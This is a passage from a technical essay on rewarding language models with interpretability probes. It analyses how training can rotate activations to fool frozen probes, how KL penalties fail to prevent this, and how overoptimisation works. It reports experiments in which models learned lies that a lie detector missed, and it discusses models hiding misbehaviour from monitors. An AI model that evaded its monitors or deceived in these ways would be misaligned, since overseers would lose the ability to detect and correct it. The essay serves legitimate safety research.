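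The task loss doesn't penalize such a rotation, but something still has to cause it. Training with gradients through the probe pushes the model toward it directly, while using the probe score as a reward doesn't.

The formula is more useful for identifying what matters than for calculating the increase in task loss. It assumes a minimum, and real training usually stops short of one. The curvature can then be negative in some directions, so moving the readout may even lower the task loss. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) describes this problem for a related calculation, which uses the same H⁻¹ to estimate how removing a training example would affect a model's predictions. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the curvature, 0.01 in that paper. In the two-weight example, this leaves the first increase in task loss at 50Δ² but nearly doubles the second, to 0.98Δ².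 The estimate is least reliable for readouts that can move with little increase in task loss, which are the ones a developer should worry about. The smaller increase also depends on moving the second weight by 9.9Δ, and the quadratic approximation may not hold that far out.

### Needing a concept and needing a direction

In the comments on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a reader suggested that the brain's readout might be robust because an accurate model of other people's feelings is so useful. Byrnes replied that this usefulness doesn't matter, because if training bypassed the readout, the accurate model would still exist but would be "invisible to the interpretability technique".

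Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) illustrates this with a made-up model of three neurons that stores "cat" at [0.8, 0, 0.35]. If a developer penalizes activations that point that way during training, the model can store "cat" somewhere else and keep using it. Removing the concept is much harder, because the model can approximate it from other concepts. Removing 90% of the model's ability to think about cats would probably do so much other damage that the model would be useless. A frozen probe fails whether the concept is moved or destroyed.

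The way people fit probes makes this worse, because a probe can succeed using information the model doesn't use. Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, points out that any sufficiently rich set of features allows an accurate linear readout, even if the features are random. Six pretrained vision models had more structure than random features would, but fell well short of representing the underlying factors in a simple linear way. These results are for images, but the same concern applies to text. A probe that drew only on what the model needs would resemble g = (1, 0), but a fitted probe will normally also put some weight on activations that merely correlate with the concept, which makes it more like (1, 0.1).

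A probe may also detect something simpler than its label suggests. Tsatsos argues that any new probe needs to be compared with a text-only classifier on prompts whose wording doesn't give the answer away. If a "harmfulness" probe mostly picks up alarming words, the model's need to understand harm does little to protect the probe from distortion. Developers can reward a readout even if its direction has no causal role in the model.

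Harmfulness is a good test because models seem to use the concept. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identifies one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model treats the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness representation.

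Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this more widely. They fitted harmfulness probes to eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, froze the probes, and applied them to 138 versions of those models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. In every version, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had in the original model, even when the version complied with most harmful requests.

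The harmfulness score may have stayed put across the 138 ordinary fine-tunes because it is hard to move or because nothing pushed on it, and we can't tell which from those fine-tunes alone. Training against the probe can help separate the two explanations. As the first section described, such training in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* moved the scores so far that a frozen harmfulness probe classified harmful completions as harmless. The two probes aren't identical, since Cao and colleagues scored the last token of the request and the other experiment scored the model's completions. Still, the result suggests that the harmfulness score had stayed in place mostly because nothing pushed on it.

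Even when training changes the concept itself, the result may not be what the developer wanted. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code in its Claude Mythos Preview model, hoping to stop overly aggressive actions. The model became more aggressive instead, apparently because it had been using those features to identify and avoid risky actions.

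### Moving the score or changing the behaviour

Rewarding a readout that is easy to distort can still work if changing the behaviour is even easier. Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance, so if there is another way to do well on the task, the intervention "only needs to be more robust than that alternative is dispreferred".

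In the two-weight example, suppose the first weight controls the behaviour the developer wants to change, and the second only moves activations relative to the probe. The developer adds −λs to the loss, with g = (1, 0.1). Training settles where the first weight has raised the score by 0.01λ and the second by λ, so 99% of the improvement comes from moving activations without changing the behaviour. A larger λ scales both parts by the same factor, so the share stays at 99%. If the two curvatures were swapped, changing the behaviour would raise the original loss only slightly and moving the activations would raise it much more, so nearly all of the improvement would come from changed behaviour.

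Training doesn't get there straight away, because the score depends ten times as strongly on the first weight and gradient descent moves that one first. With a step size of 0.001, the behaviour accounts for 99% of the rise in the score after one update, half after 1,000 updates, and less than 2% after 100,000. The behaviour stops improving early on but doesn't get worse again, while the score keeps rising. A developer who ran only a short experiment would conclude that the method worked.

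In a real model, training may quickly fool a probe with only a small change to the model, leaving the behaviour in place. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that a behaviour such as reward hacking (getting a high reward by cheating on the task) probably involves circuits all over the model, while a probe reads a single direction. According to the post, gradient descent takes a long time to change large circuits but can very easily rotate one representation a little. The post offers this as an intuition and doesn't measure how long either change takes.

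*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) comes closer to a test, because it compares a frozen probe with probes refitted throughout training. With the frozen probe, the activations moved and the model's outputs stayed largely harmful. Refitted probes follow the activations, so moving them doesn't work for long. With these probes, the model complied with far fewer harmful requests and became only modestly less useful. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting directions. The behaviour could therefore have changed under the frozen probe too, but moving the activations was easier.

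### The dispute over training on interpretability

People who disagree about this kind of training are often disagreeing about the ratio between these two costs, though not always.

Item 27 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022) is the classic argument against rewarding a readout. Byrnes accepts its warning that some of the pressure improves the model's thoughts and the rest makes its bad thoughts harder to spot. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how large each part is. The formula supports him in that some of the pressure will nearly always go into evading the detector, since a readout that is hard to move in every direction would be very unusual, but that share could be 1% or 99%.

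*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's warning and argues that different methods could reduce misalignment and interpretability at vastly different rates. It ranks four methods from worst to best: gradients through the probe, a probe score as a reward, a reward read from a frozen copy, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires. The post predicts that future alignment methods will look like the better ones, but concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligence actively working out how to subvert the probe.

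Zvi Mowshowitz proposes a stricter rule in "The Most Forbidden Technique" (March 2025). A developer may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique used to analyse that method. He argues that developers need the analysis to find out that a model is misbehaving, and that training on it teaches the model to hide its thinking. A favourable ratio doesn't fully answer this objection, because even a little evasion matters if it ruins the only monitor a developer has.

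A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* calculated when it would be worth training on a monitor. Suppose ordinary training produces an aligned model 60% of the time, a misaligned model that the monitor catches 30% of the time, and a misaligned model that it misses 10% of the time. A company that discards every model it catches and tries again ends up with a misaligned model 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 14%, of the time. If it trains on the monitor instead, it can no longer rely on the monitor to catch misaligned models, so training has to reduce misalignment from 40% to about 14% to break even. The post's author objected that real models aren't wholly aligned or wholly misaligned. That objection is fair, and the calculation also assumes that a company would keep discarding models. But it shows why making most models better may not be enough.

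Goodfire is the best-known company on the other side. In *Intentional design* (2026), it sets out a plan to use interpretability to shape what a model learns from each training example, and promises to develop the approach responsibly.

Nanda thinks researchers should investigate training on models' internals. He argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept outputs as a proxy but forbid internals. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to be the test that developers must protect, and writes that there are no lie detectors he trusts. He doesn't know whether using these methods on frontier models would be good overall. One commenter replied that developers need some detector they haven't trained on, because if they train directly on the internals and stop seeing the bad behaviour, the obvious explanation is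 that the model now hides it. The commenter also expected AI companies to adopt any useful method until someone proved that it causes hiding, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that non-linear probes may still work after a method breaks linear ones, and that the hiding would be easy to demonstrate.

He is more worried about refitting a probe during training, because it puts pressure on "the property of being probeable" and not just on one direction. If a model can no longer evade the probe by moving the concept, it might learn to represent the concept in a form that no linear probe can find. So far this hasn't happened for harmfulness. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that a fresh linear probe still worked at every layer after training against refitted ones. The result could be different with a longer run, or with a concept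 whose detection reduces the model's reward more.

Another view is that the danger depends on how easily training can distort a feature without impairing the model's reasoning, and on how strongly training favours the associated behaviour. This is close to the formula. By that standard, a linear probe is a poor choice for a behaviour like avoiding shutdown, which is useful for almost any goal. Most people who propose training on a probe haven't explained why distorting the probe should be harder than changing the behaviour.

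*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* warns that if a company returns to capabilities training after training on interpretability, new bad behaviours will appear. The next round of interpretability training would remove the ones it can detect, so the undetectable ones would accumulate over many rounds. The post therefore recommends that companies run their safety evaluations on the version of the model from before any interpretability training.

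*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026, adopts Daniel Kokotajlo's red line that developers may train on any measure of alignment, including internals, as long as they keep other, uncorrelated measures for validation. The review argues that this is easier with probes than with monitors of a model's written reasoning, because a developer can hold back probes from other layers or fit new ones after training. But monitors can be correlated either because they share blind spots or because training against one degrades the other. For example, frozen probes at different layers look independent, but a single rotation of the residual stream would throw them all off, and only newly fitted probes would still work.

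## What a KL penalty holds in place and what it leaves free

A developer who rewards a readout can add a KL penalty, the standard protection against an imperfect reward, to keep the policy close to a reference model. This slows the policy's drift towards outputs that the readout scores wrongly, but such outputs can still come to dominate at a surprisingly low KL divergence. The penalty also doesn't stop activations from changing, as long as the outputs stay the same.

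### The best policy under the penalty

Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the reward for an output, π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to control theory and credits Ziegler and colleagues with bringing it to language models in 2019. At β = 0, the reference model drops out of the objective.

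The best policy has a simple form. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own outputs, so moving a little probability onto an output y changes the objective at a rate of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. At the optimum this rate is the same for every output, since otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from one output to another. That makes log(π/π₀) equal to r/β plus a constant, so

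π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means that the probabilities still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

If two outputs earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. If one earns d more than the other, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of exp(d/β). A false statement therefore gets the same boost as a true one with the same reward.

If a readout wrongly gives a score of 1 to 0.1% of the reference model's outputs and gives all the others 0.5, the odds of a wrongly scored output grow by a factor of exp(0.5/β).

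| β | Factor on the odds | Misjudged share | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 13% | 0.565 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 96% | 0.978 | 6.4 |

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If each output is 500 tokens long, 6.4 nats is about 0.013 per token, as if the policy had made each token it writes about 1.3% more probable than the reference model did. A developer who watched only the per-token average would see a small number even though the readout was wrong about nearly everything the policy wrote.

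The KL penalty for favoring rare outputs is small because it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. Restricting the policy to one kind of output produces a KL divergence of ln(1/q) nats, where q is that kind's share of the reference model's outputs. This is 6.9 nats for outputs that were one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. The penalty is much more effective against outputs that the reference model would almost never write. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a whole sequence can have an extremely small probability even though every token in it has some chance of appearing.

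A KL penalty therefore protects well against gibberish that happens to score well. It protects less well against fluent falsehoods, because the reference model already writes them occasionally, and these are the main concern when the reward is for truthfulness. Picking the highest-scoring of many samples favours the same outputs without any training, as the next section describes.

### How training departs from the formula

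Training may never reach the best policy. Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. According to the RLHF Book, RLHF traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss.

This placement affects what training optimises. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's usual version of the penalty gives a biased gradient, so training doesn't optimise the objective above. In another version, the penalty's expected gradient is zero, so a developer can set a KL coefficient and get no penalty on average. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on maths with several versions, the one with zero expected gradient was often unstable. Versions with an unbiased gradient produced better models,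 both on maths and on other subjects.

Even with exact gradients and a correctly placed penalty, a policy can lose good outputs before it reaches the optimum. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case where the base model needs at most six attempts, on average, to produce a best answer. Basic policy-gradient training then drives the probability of that answer close to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it has to be weak for the policy to get near the maximum reward, and a weak penalty opposes the change strongly only after the probability has already fallen.

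Huang and colleagues recommend resetting the reference to the latest policy every so often, which some published GRPO recipes already do. This lets the developer use a stronger penalty in each round, but it weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π₀ exp(kr/β).

In the example above, one round at β = 0.5 raises the misjudged share to only 0.3%. The share reaches 13% after five rounds and 96% after ten, the same as after a single round at β = 0.05. The KL for any single round is at most about 0.12 nats, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing which model it is measured against.

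### Heavy-tailed errors

In the example, no output could score more than 1. A linear probe's raw score, w·h + b, has no built-in upper limit, so a few outputs might mistakenly get extremely high scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what a KL penalty does in that situation. They treat the reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error, and examine how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

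A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. When the heavy tail comes from error in the reward and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy can end up with no more true value than the reference model.

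The proof uses a policy that raises the share of outputs with errors above t to c/t, for some constant c. With c = 10, these outputs add at least 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when errors originally exceed t with probability 1/t² (heavy-tailed) and with probability e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

| Threshold t | New share above t | Cost with a heavy tail (nats) | Cost with a light tail (nats) |
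|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can exploit rarer and rarer errors with less and less KL divergence, whereas with a light tail the divergence required stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

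The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist, but reinforcement learning may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails, and the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring token strings found one so improbable that using it in 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

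A developer can rule out the extreme case by bounding the reward, for instance by converting the probe's score to a probability between 0 and 1. But the rewards in the earlier example were also bounded, and misjudged outputs still reached 96%. Errors are also unlikely to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why earlier experiments found that true performance fell under heavy optimisation, even though reward models look light-tailed.

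### Moving the readout at zero KL

A KL penalty compares two models' output probabilities. If training changes the activations and leaves the outputs alone, the penalty is zero.

In a small example network, the hidden layer produces the toy activations from the first section, and the next layer computes z = h₁ + h₂ − 3. The network classifies a statement as true when z is positive. For statements A to D, z is 1, 1, −1 and −2, so it classifies all four correctly. The frozen probe, s = 2h₁ + h₂ − 4, scores them 3, 1, −1 and −3.

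1. Add w = (2, 1) to the hidden layer's constants. Every statement's activations shift by (2, 1).
2. The probe's score rises by w·w = 5 for every statement, so the scores become 8, 6, 4 and 2. The probe now marks all four as true.
3. The sum h₁ + h₂ rises by 3. Change the next layer's constant from −3 to −6, and z is again 1, 1, −1 and −2.

The outputs are identical for every possible input, so the KL divergence is exactly zero and the value of β makes no difference. Shifting the activations by 100w instead would raise every score by 500, and the KL divergence would still be zero. If a developer adds −λs to the loss along with a KL penalty, the score can therefore rise without limit while the penalty stays at zero.

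This shift keeps the statements in the same order, so it breaks the threshold (meaning 4) but not the ranking (meaning 3). The sign reversal in the previous section breaks both at zero KL. Many transformers rescale activations between layers, which would stop a constant shift from cancelling exactly, but a rotation of the residual stream can still cancel exactly because it doesn't change the length of the activation vector.

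Under a KL penalty, a policy can still raise the readout by shifting its activations in ways that barely change its output. This risk is greatest when gradients pass through the readout, because they push directly towards such shifts. A later section reports frozen probes that failed despite a KL term. If a separate, fixed model reads the policy's text to produce the readout, the policy can gain only by changing what it writes, which the KL penalty restrains.

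A KL penalty may still not restrain the policy enough. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports on training that rewarded a model's certainty about its own output. This reward also comes from the model itself, though it isn't a concept readout, and it depends on the output probabilities that a KL penalty compares. Training tended to collapse into short, repetitive outputs with high certainty, and a penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

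### An experiment with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a lie detector that influences preference labels makes a model honest or teaches it to lie undetected. They used a fixed readout as the detector and varied the strength of the KL penalty.

1. **Build the dataset.** DolusChat has about 65,000 examples. Each has a system prompt with several pieces of information, a user's question about them, and two responses. One response is truthful, and the information in the prompt directly contradicts the other. In one example, an executive asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant either admits or denies that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.
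2. **Fit the detector.** Cundy and Gleave fitted a logistic regression to activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5% of the examples. Its AUROC was 0.993. They varied the threshold to control how many lies it caught. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% it caught roughly 70% of lies, and at 1% roughly 90%.
3. **Label the remaining examples.** A lie that escaped the detector was worth 2, a truthful response 1, and a lie that the detector caught −1. Cundy and Gleave turned these values into noisy preferences, in which an undetected lie beat the truth about 73% of the time.
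4. **Train the policy.** Some policies learned from the labelled pairs directly, through DPO. For others, Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the same pairs and then used GRPO, with a KL penalty towards a fine-tuned reference model.
5. **Measure deception.** GPT-4o judged whether each policy's responses to new prompts were deceptive. It agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

The values in step 3 represent cheap labellers who prefer lies unless the detector warns them. The objective therefore favoured undetected lies over the truth, which makes this a harsher test than rewarding a truthfulness score alone. Goodfire's hallucination training, by comparison, gave the policy no extra reward for false claims.

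**GRPO against DPO.** When the detector caught less than about three quarters of lies, GRPO produced policies that lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than 90%, GRPO produced mostly honest ones. DPO's deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy. Cundy and Gleave give details of three policies:

| Method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive responses after training |
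|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in 22% of its responses, often on prompts in which someone was forcing the assistant to lie. A lying rate just below 25% after DPO would therefore be no improvement, though 15% is a modest one.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. Under GRPO, the policy generates its own responses and gets a reward for each, so it can learn which lies get high rewards. Under DPO, it trains on only one fixed pair of responses per prompt. It can learn that labellers prefer lies overall, but it has much less chance to learn which lies the detector misses.

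The expected rewards support this reading. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns 2 − 3t on average, which is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth whenever t is above one third. A policy that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore have been honest even with the 57% detector. The GRPO policy lied 93% of the time, so training had selected for lies that the detector missed.

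A more accurate detector helps partly because it misses fewer lies, so the reward model is trained on fewer examples of rewarded lies and is less likely to learn to recognise them. When Cundy and Gleave used a reward model that reproduced the labels more accurately, deception generally rose at a given level of detector accuracy. They expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, so a detector that is accurate enough now may not remain so as models grow.

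The detector also needs to avoid false alarms. In one variant, any response that set off the detector got a low value without further checking, even if it was true. In preliminary results, some of these policies became more deceptive again as the detection rate approached 100%, possibly because the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about the detector.

With the detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception under GRPO fell towards zero as the strength of the KL penalty, β, increased. Below β = 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies, and the text also degenerated as β fell. β mattered much less with the detector that caught about 90% of lies. It made no significant difference to DPO.

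The formula for the best policy suggests that the penalty wasn't the only thing keeping policies honest. Cundy and Gleave's default β was 0.1, and an undetected lie was worth 1 more in reward than the truth. If the reward model had reproduced those values exactly, the odds of an undetected lie relative to the truth would have grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The same factor raised outputs from 0.1% to 96% in the bottom row of the first table. Much of the honesty at that setting probably came from the reward model's failure to recognize some undetected lies as more rewarding, as Cundy and Gleave also conclude for the 90% detector.

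The detector read the original model's activations for both labelling and the main evaluation. The experiment therefore tests meaning 5, the readout's accuracy on what the trained policy writes. It can't show whether a policy would shift its own activations to avoid a detector that reads them.

The detector remained somewhat useful on the deceptive policy's outputs. Nearly all of the 93% policy's responses scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught more of the lies but also raised more false alarms.

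Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, methods with little exploration, strong KL regularisation and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. They say the reference model should be trusted and honest, because a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model's behaviour, including any lying.

### Who still uses a KL penalty

Many published recipes for reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves it out because long reasoning can take the policy far from its starting point anyway. *MiMo* (2025), from Xiaomi, reports that training stayed stable without it. *Magistral* (2025), from Mistral, notes that keeping a copy of the reference model uses compute, and that GRPO policies diverge substantially even with the penalty. *Olmo 3* (December 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes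 removing the penalty as common practice.

*Olmo 3* reports that removing the KL penalty didn't lead to over-optimisation, even though not all of the rewards were checkable. Alongside maths and code, the training included open-ended chat, which another language model scored.

DeepSeek took a middle position. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for maths. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate specialist models with GRPO, using settings close to those in DeepSeek's earlier work. It then replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from teachers' feedback on its own outputs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new post-training algorithms.

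Smaller studies from 2026 are just as varied:

- *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero because the penalty would discourage behaviour that the starting model rarely shows.
- *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty for a more mundane reason, which is that the reference model didn't fit in memory on two GPUs.
- *Euston* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001 and acknowledges that this leaves the policy a lot of freedom.
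- *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) uses 0.01.

Removing the KL penalty can do harm. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty got worse over training when rewards were sparse. That penalty compared the policy with the recent version that had generated the training data, so it stabilised the updates without tying the policy to an original model.

*DAPO* keeps clipping, which also compares the policy with a recent version of itself. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability much outside 0.8 to 1.28 times its value when the current batch was generated. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so many small changes can still add up to a large one.

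These recipes weaken the first section's contrast between ordinary post-training and training on a probe, because many ordinary runs no longer use a KL penalty to stay close to a reference model. Most features seem to survive without the penalty, as in Shi and colleagues' runs, so the main remaining difference is what the training rewards.

The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when the reward is hard to exploit. *DAPO* rewards correct final answers to avoid the reward hacking that learned reward models are prone to, and *Euston* makes a similar point about its true-or-false labels. A probe's score is a learned reward, so that justification doesn't apply to it. A developer who added a probe to a standard reasoning recipe would probably be training with little or no KL penalty in the situation where the penalty is most useful.

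Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether the penalties they used would be practical for frontier models, because developers of reasoning models are using lower and lower KL coefficients. With their 70% detector, most responses were undetected lies when the coefficient β was below 0.05, and all four of the smaller 2026 studies listed above use 0.01 or less. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, since studies scale rewards and estimate the KL divergence differently.

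## Selecting outputs for a high score, and for how long

With a weak KL penalty or none, little stops a policy from moving towards the outputs that score highest, so the readout has to be accurate on those outputs in particular. Developers usually measure accuracy on a fixed set of examples, and a readout can do very well on such a test but still fail on outputs selected for high scores.

### Average accuracy and accuracy at the top

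In the first example of the previous section, the readout mistakenly gave 0.1% of the reference model's outputs a score of 1, and it gave all the others 0.5. A test set of 500 random outputs has a 61% chance of containing none of these mistakes. A bigger test set would include some, but the readout's AUROC would hardly change, because AUROC averages over random pairs. If a fraction f of the negative examples get scores that are too high, AUROC falls by at most f.

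In *best-of-n sampling*, a developer draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the model. This readout is wrong about roughly 0.1% of the model's outputs, and the developer keeps a misjudged output whenever the n outputs include one. That happens 1.6% of the time when n is 16, 63% when n is 1,000 and 99% when n is 5,000.

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector had an AUROC of 0.993, yet one GRPO policy still learned to give mostly lies that the detector missed. Editing a prompt can be enough to exploit a scorer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated prompt edit that raised a judge model's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit made the explanations use vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

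### The best of 16 samples

Suppose a readout's score is the true level of the concept plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the concept and 0.5 for the error. The score's variance is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.766 on average, so the best of 16 samples scores 1.766 × 1.118 ≈ 1.97. To find out how much of this is concept, use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for this case. An output with score s has an expected concept level of

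s × Var(concept) / (Var(concept) + Var(error)) = s × 1/1.25 = 0.8s.

So 80% of the gain, or 1.58, comes from the concept, and the other 0.39 comes from error. The KL divergence from the original model is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats. With more samples, the gain grows but the concept's share stays at 80%.

That result depends on the shape of the errors as well as their size. A second readout might be exactly right about 99% of outputs, score 0.5% of them too high by 5, and score another 0.5% too low by 5. Its errors would have a standard deviation of 0.5, like the first readout's, but it would rank 99% of random pairs of outputs correctly, compared with 85% for the first. The table shows how much of the gain in score is a gain in the concept itself when a developer selects outputs with each readout.

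| Samples | KL (nats) | Normal errors | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6 of 2.0 (80%) | 1.6 of 2.0 (81%) |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.2 of 2.8 (80%) | 1.6 of 3.5 (45%) |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.9 of 3.6 (80%) | 1.1 of 6.1 (18%) |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.4 of 4.3 (80%) | 2.2 of 7.2 (31%) |

At 16 samples, the two readouts are equally good. At 1,000, the second readout's winners score three times as high as they did at 16 but contain less of the concept, because nearly all of them are overrated outputs. The winners' concept level recovers at 10,000 only because the sample then contains about 50 overrated outputs, and the best of those has quite a high concept level. If the errors were heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense, the concept level would not recover. The winner would eventually be whichever output had the most extreme error, and its concept level would be no higher than average.

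### Outputs that sampling would almost never find

Best-of-n can only return something the original model wrote. Training can go further by building up a habit in small steps.

Suppose each output has 20 sentences, and the readout adds 0.5 to the score for every sentence with a confident tone. The original model writes 5% of its sentences that way, so an output has one on average. The readout's errors again have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and best-of-16 would again mostly increase the concept itself. The chance that all 20 sentences are confident is about 1 in 10²⁶, so no feasible number of samples would produce such an output.

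Reinforcement learning can reach such an output gradually, without having to sample one at the start. Outputs with three confident sentences tend to score higher than outputs with one, so training makes the confident tone more common, and the next batch contains some outputs with five or six. If this continues until every sentence is confident, the error has grown by 9.5. Truthfulness can't keep growing in the same way, because a statement can't be more than wholly true. If the concept has still gained only 1.58, as it did under best-of-16, it accounts for only 14% of the total improvement. A KL penalty would help, but at β = 0.1 the best policy would still write 89% of its sentences confidently.

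Wahi similarly argues that training in general, because it changes the weights, can make a behaviour common even if sampling would never have found it in practice.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as optimisation against an imperfect score continues. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the truth. They used its judgements to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimised outputs against the proxies, and checked the results with the large model. With d = √KL, the gain in true reward followed

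- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is not the strength of a KL penalty. For best-of-n, α is the initial gain per unit of d. For reinforcement learning, it is the gain at d = 1. In both curves, β measures how quickly further optimisation stops helping and starts to do harm. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

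In the normal example above, the score rises by about 1.5 per unit of d and the concept by about 1.2, so α is about 1.2 and β is roughly zero. α is below 1.5 because some of the selection is for noise, an effect Gao and colleagues call regressional Goodhart. With this effect alone, true reward would keep rising with the score. They found that it eventually fell, so some of the proxies' errors must have been more damaging, like the rare large errors in the second readout.

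Several of their other findings bear on a rewarded probe:

- Larger proxies and more training data gave better true rewards. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.
- There was weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out data stood up to best-of-1,000 about equally well. Test performance is therefore some guide to robustness, at least among reward models trained in the same way.
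- A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest true reward at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.
- A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the policy went but did not improve the true reward at any given distance, although this result may depend on the training settings.

Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If that held throughout, a run would lose its entire gain by 2.7 times the number of steps it took to reach the peak.

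Later work has extended the curves and made them look less universal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true reward, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for a bias towards long answers didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

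A rise followed by a fall is only one possible pattern for true reward. Wahi reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) identified conditions under which it keeps improving, falls from the start, or falls and then improves. For instance, if a readout's only error is to score every output too high by the same amount, selecting for its score does no harm.

The KL formula for best-of-n turned out to be only an upper limit, a result Wahi credits to Beirami and colleagues (2025). In the example with 0.1% misjudged outputs, the limit for 1,000 samples is 5.9 nats, but the actual divergence is 3.7 because most outputs have the same score.

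### How long is a short run?

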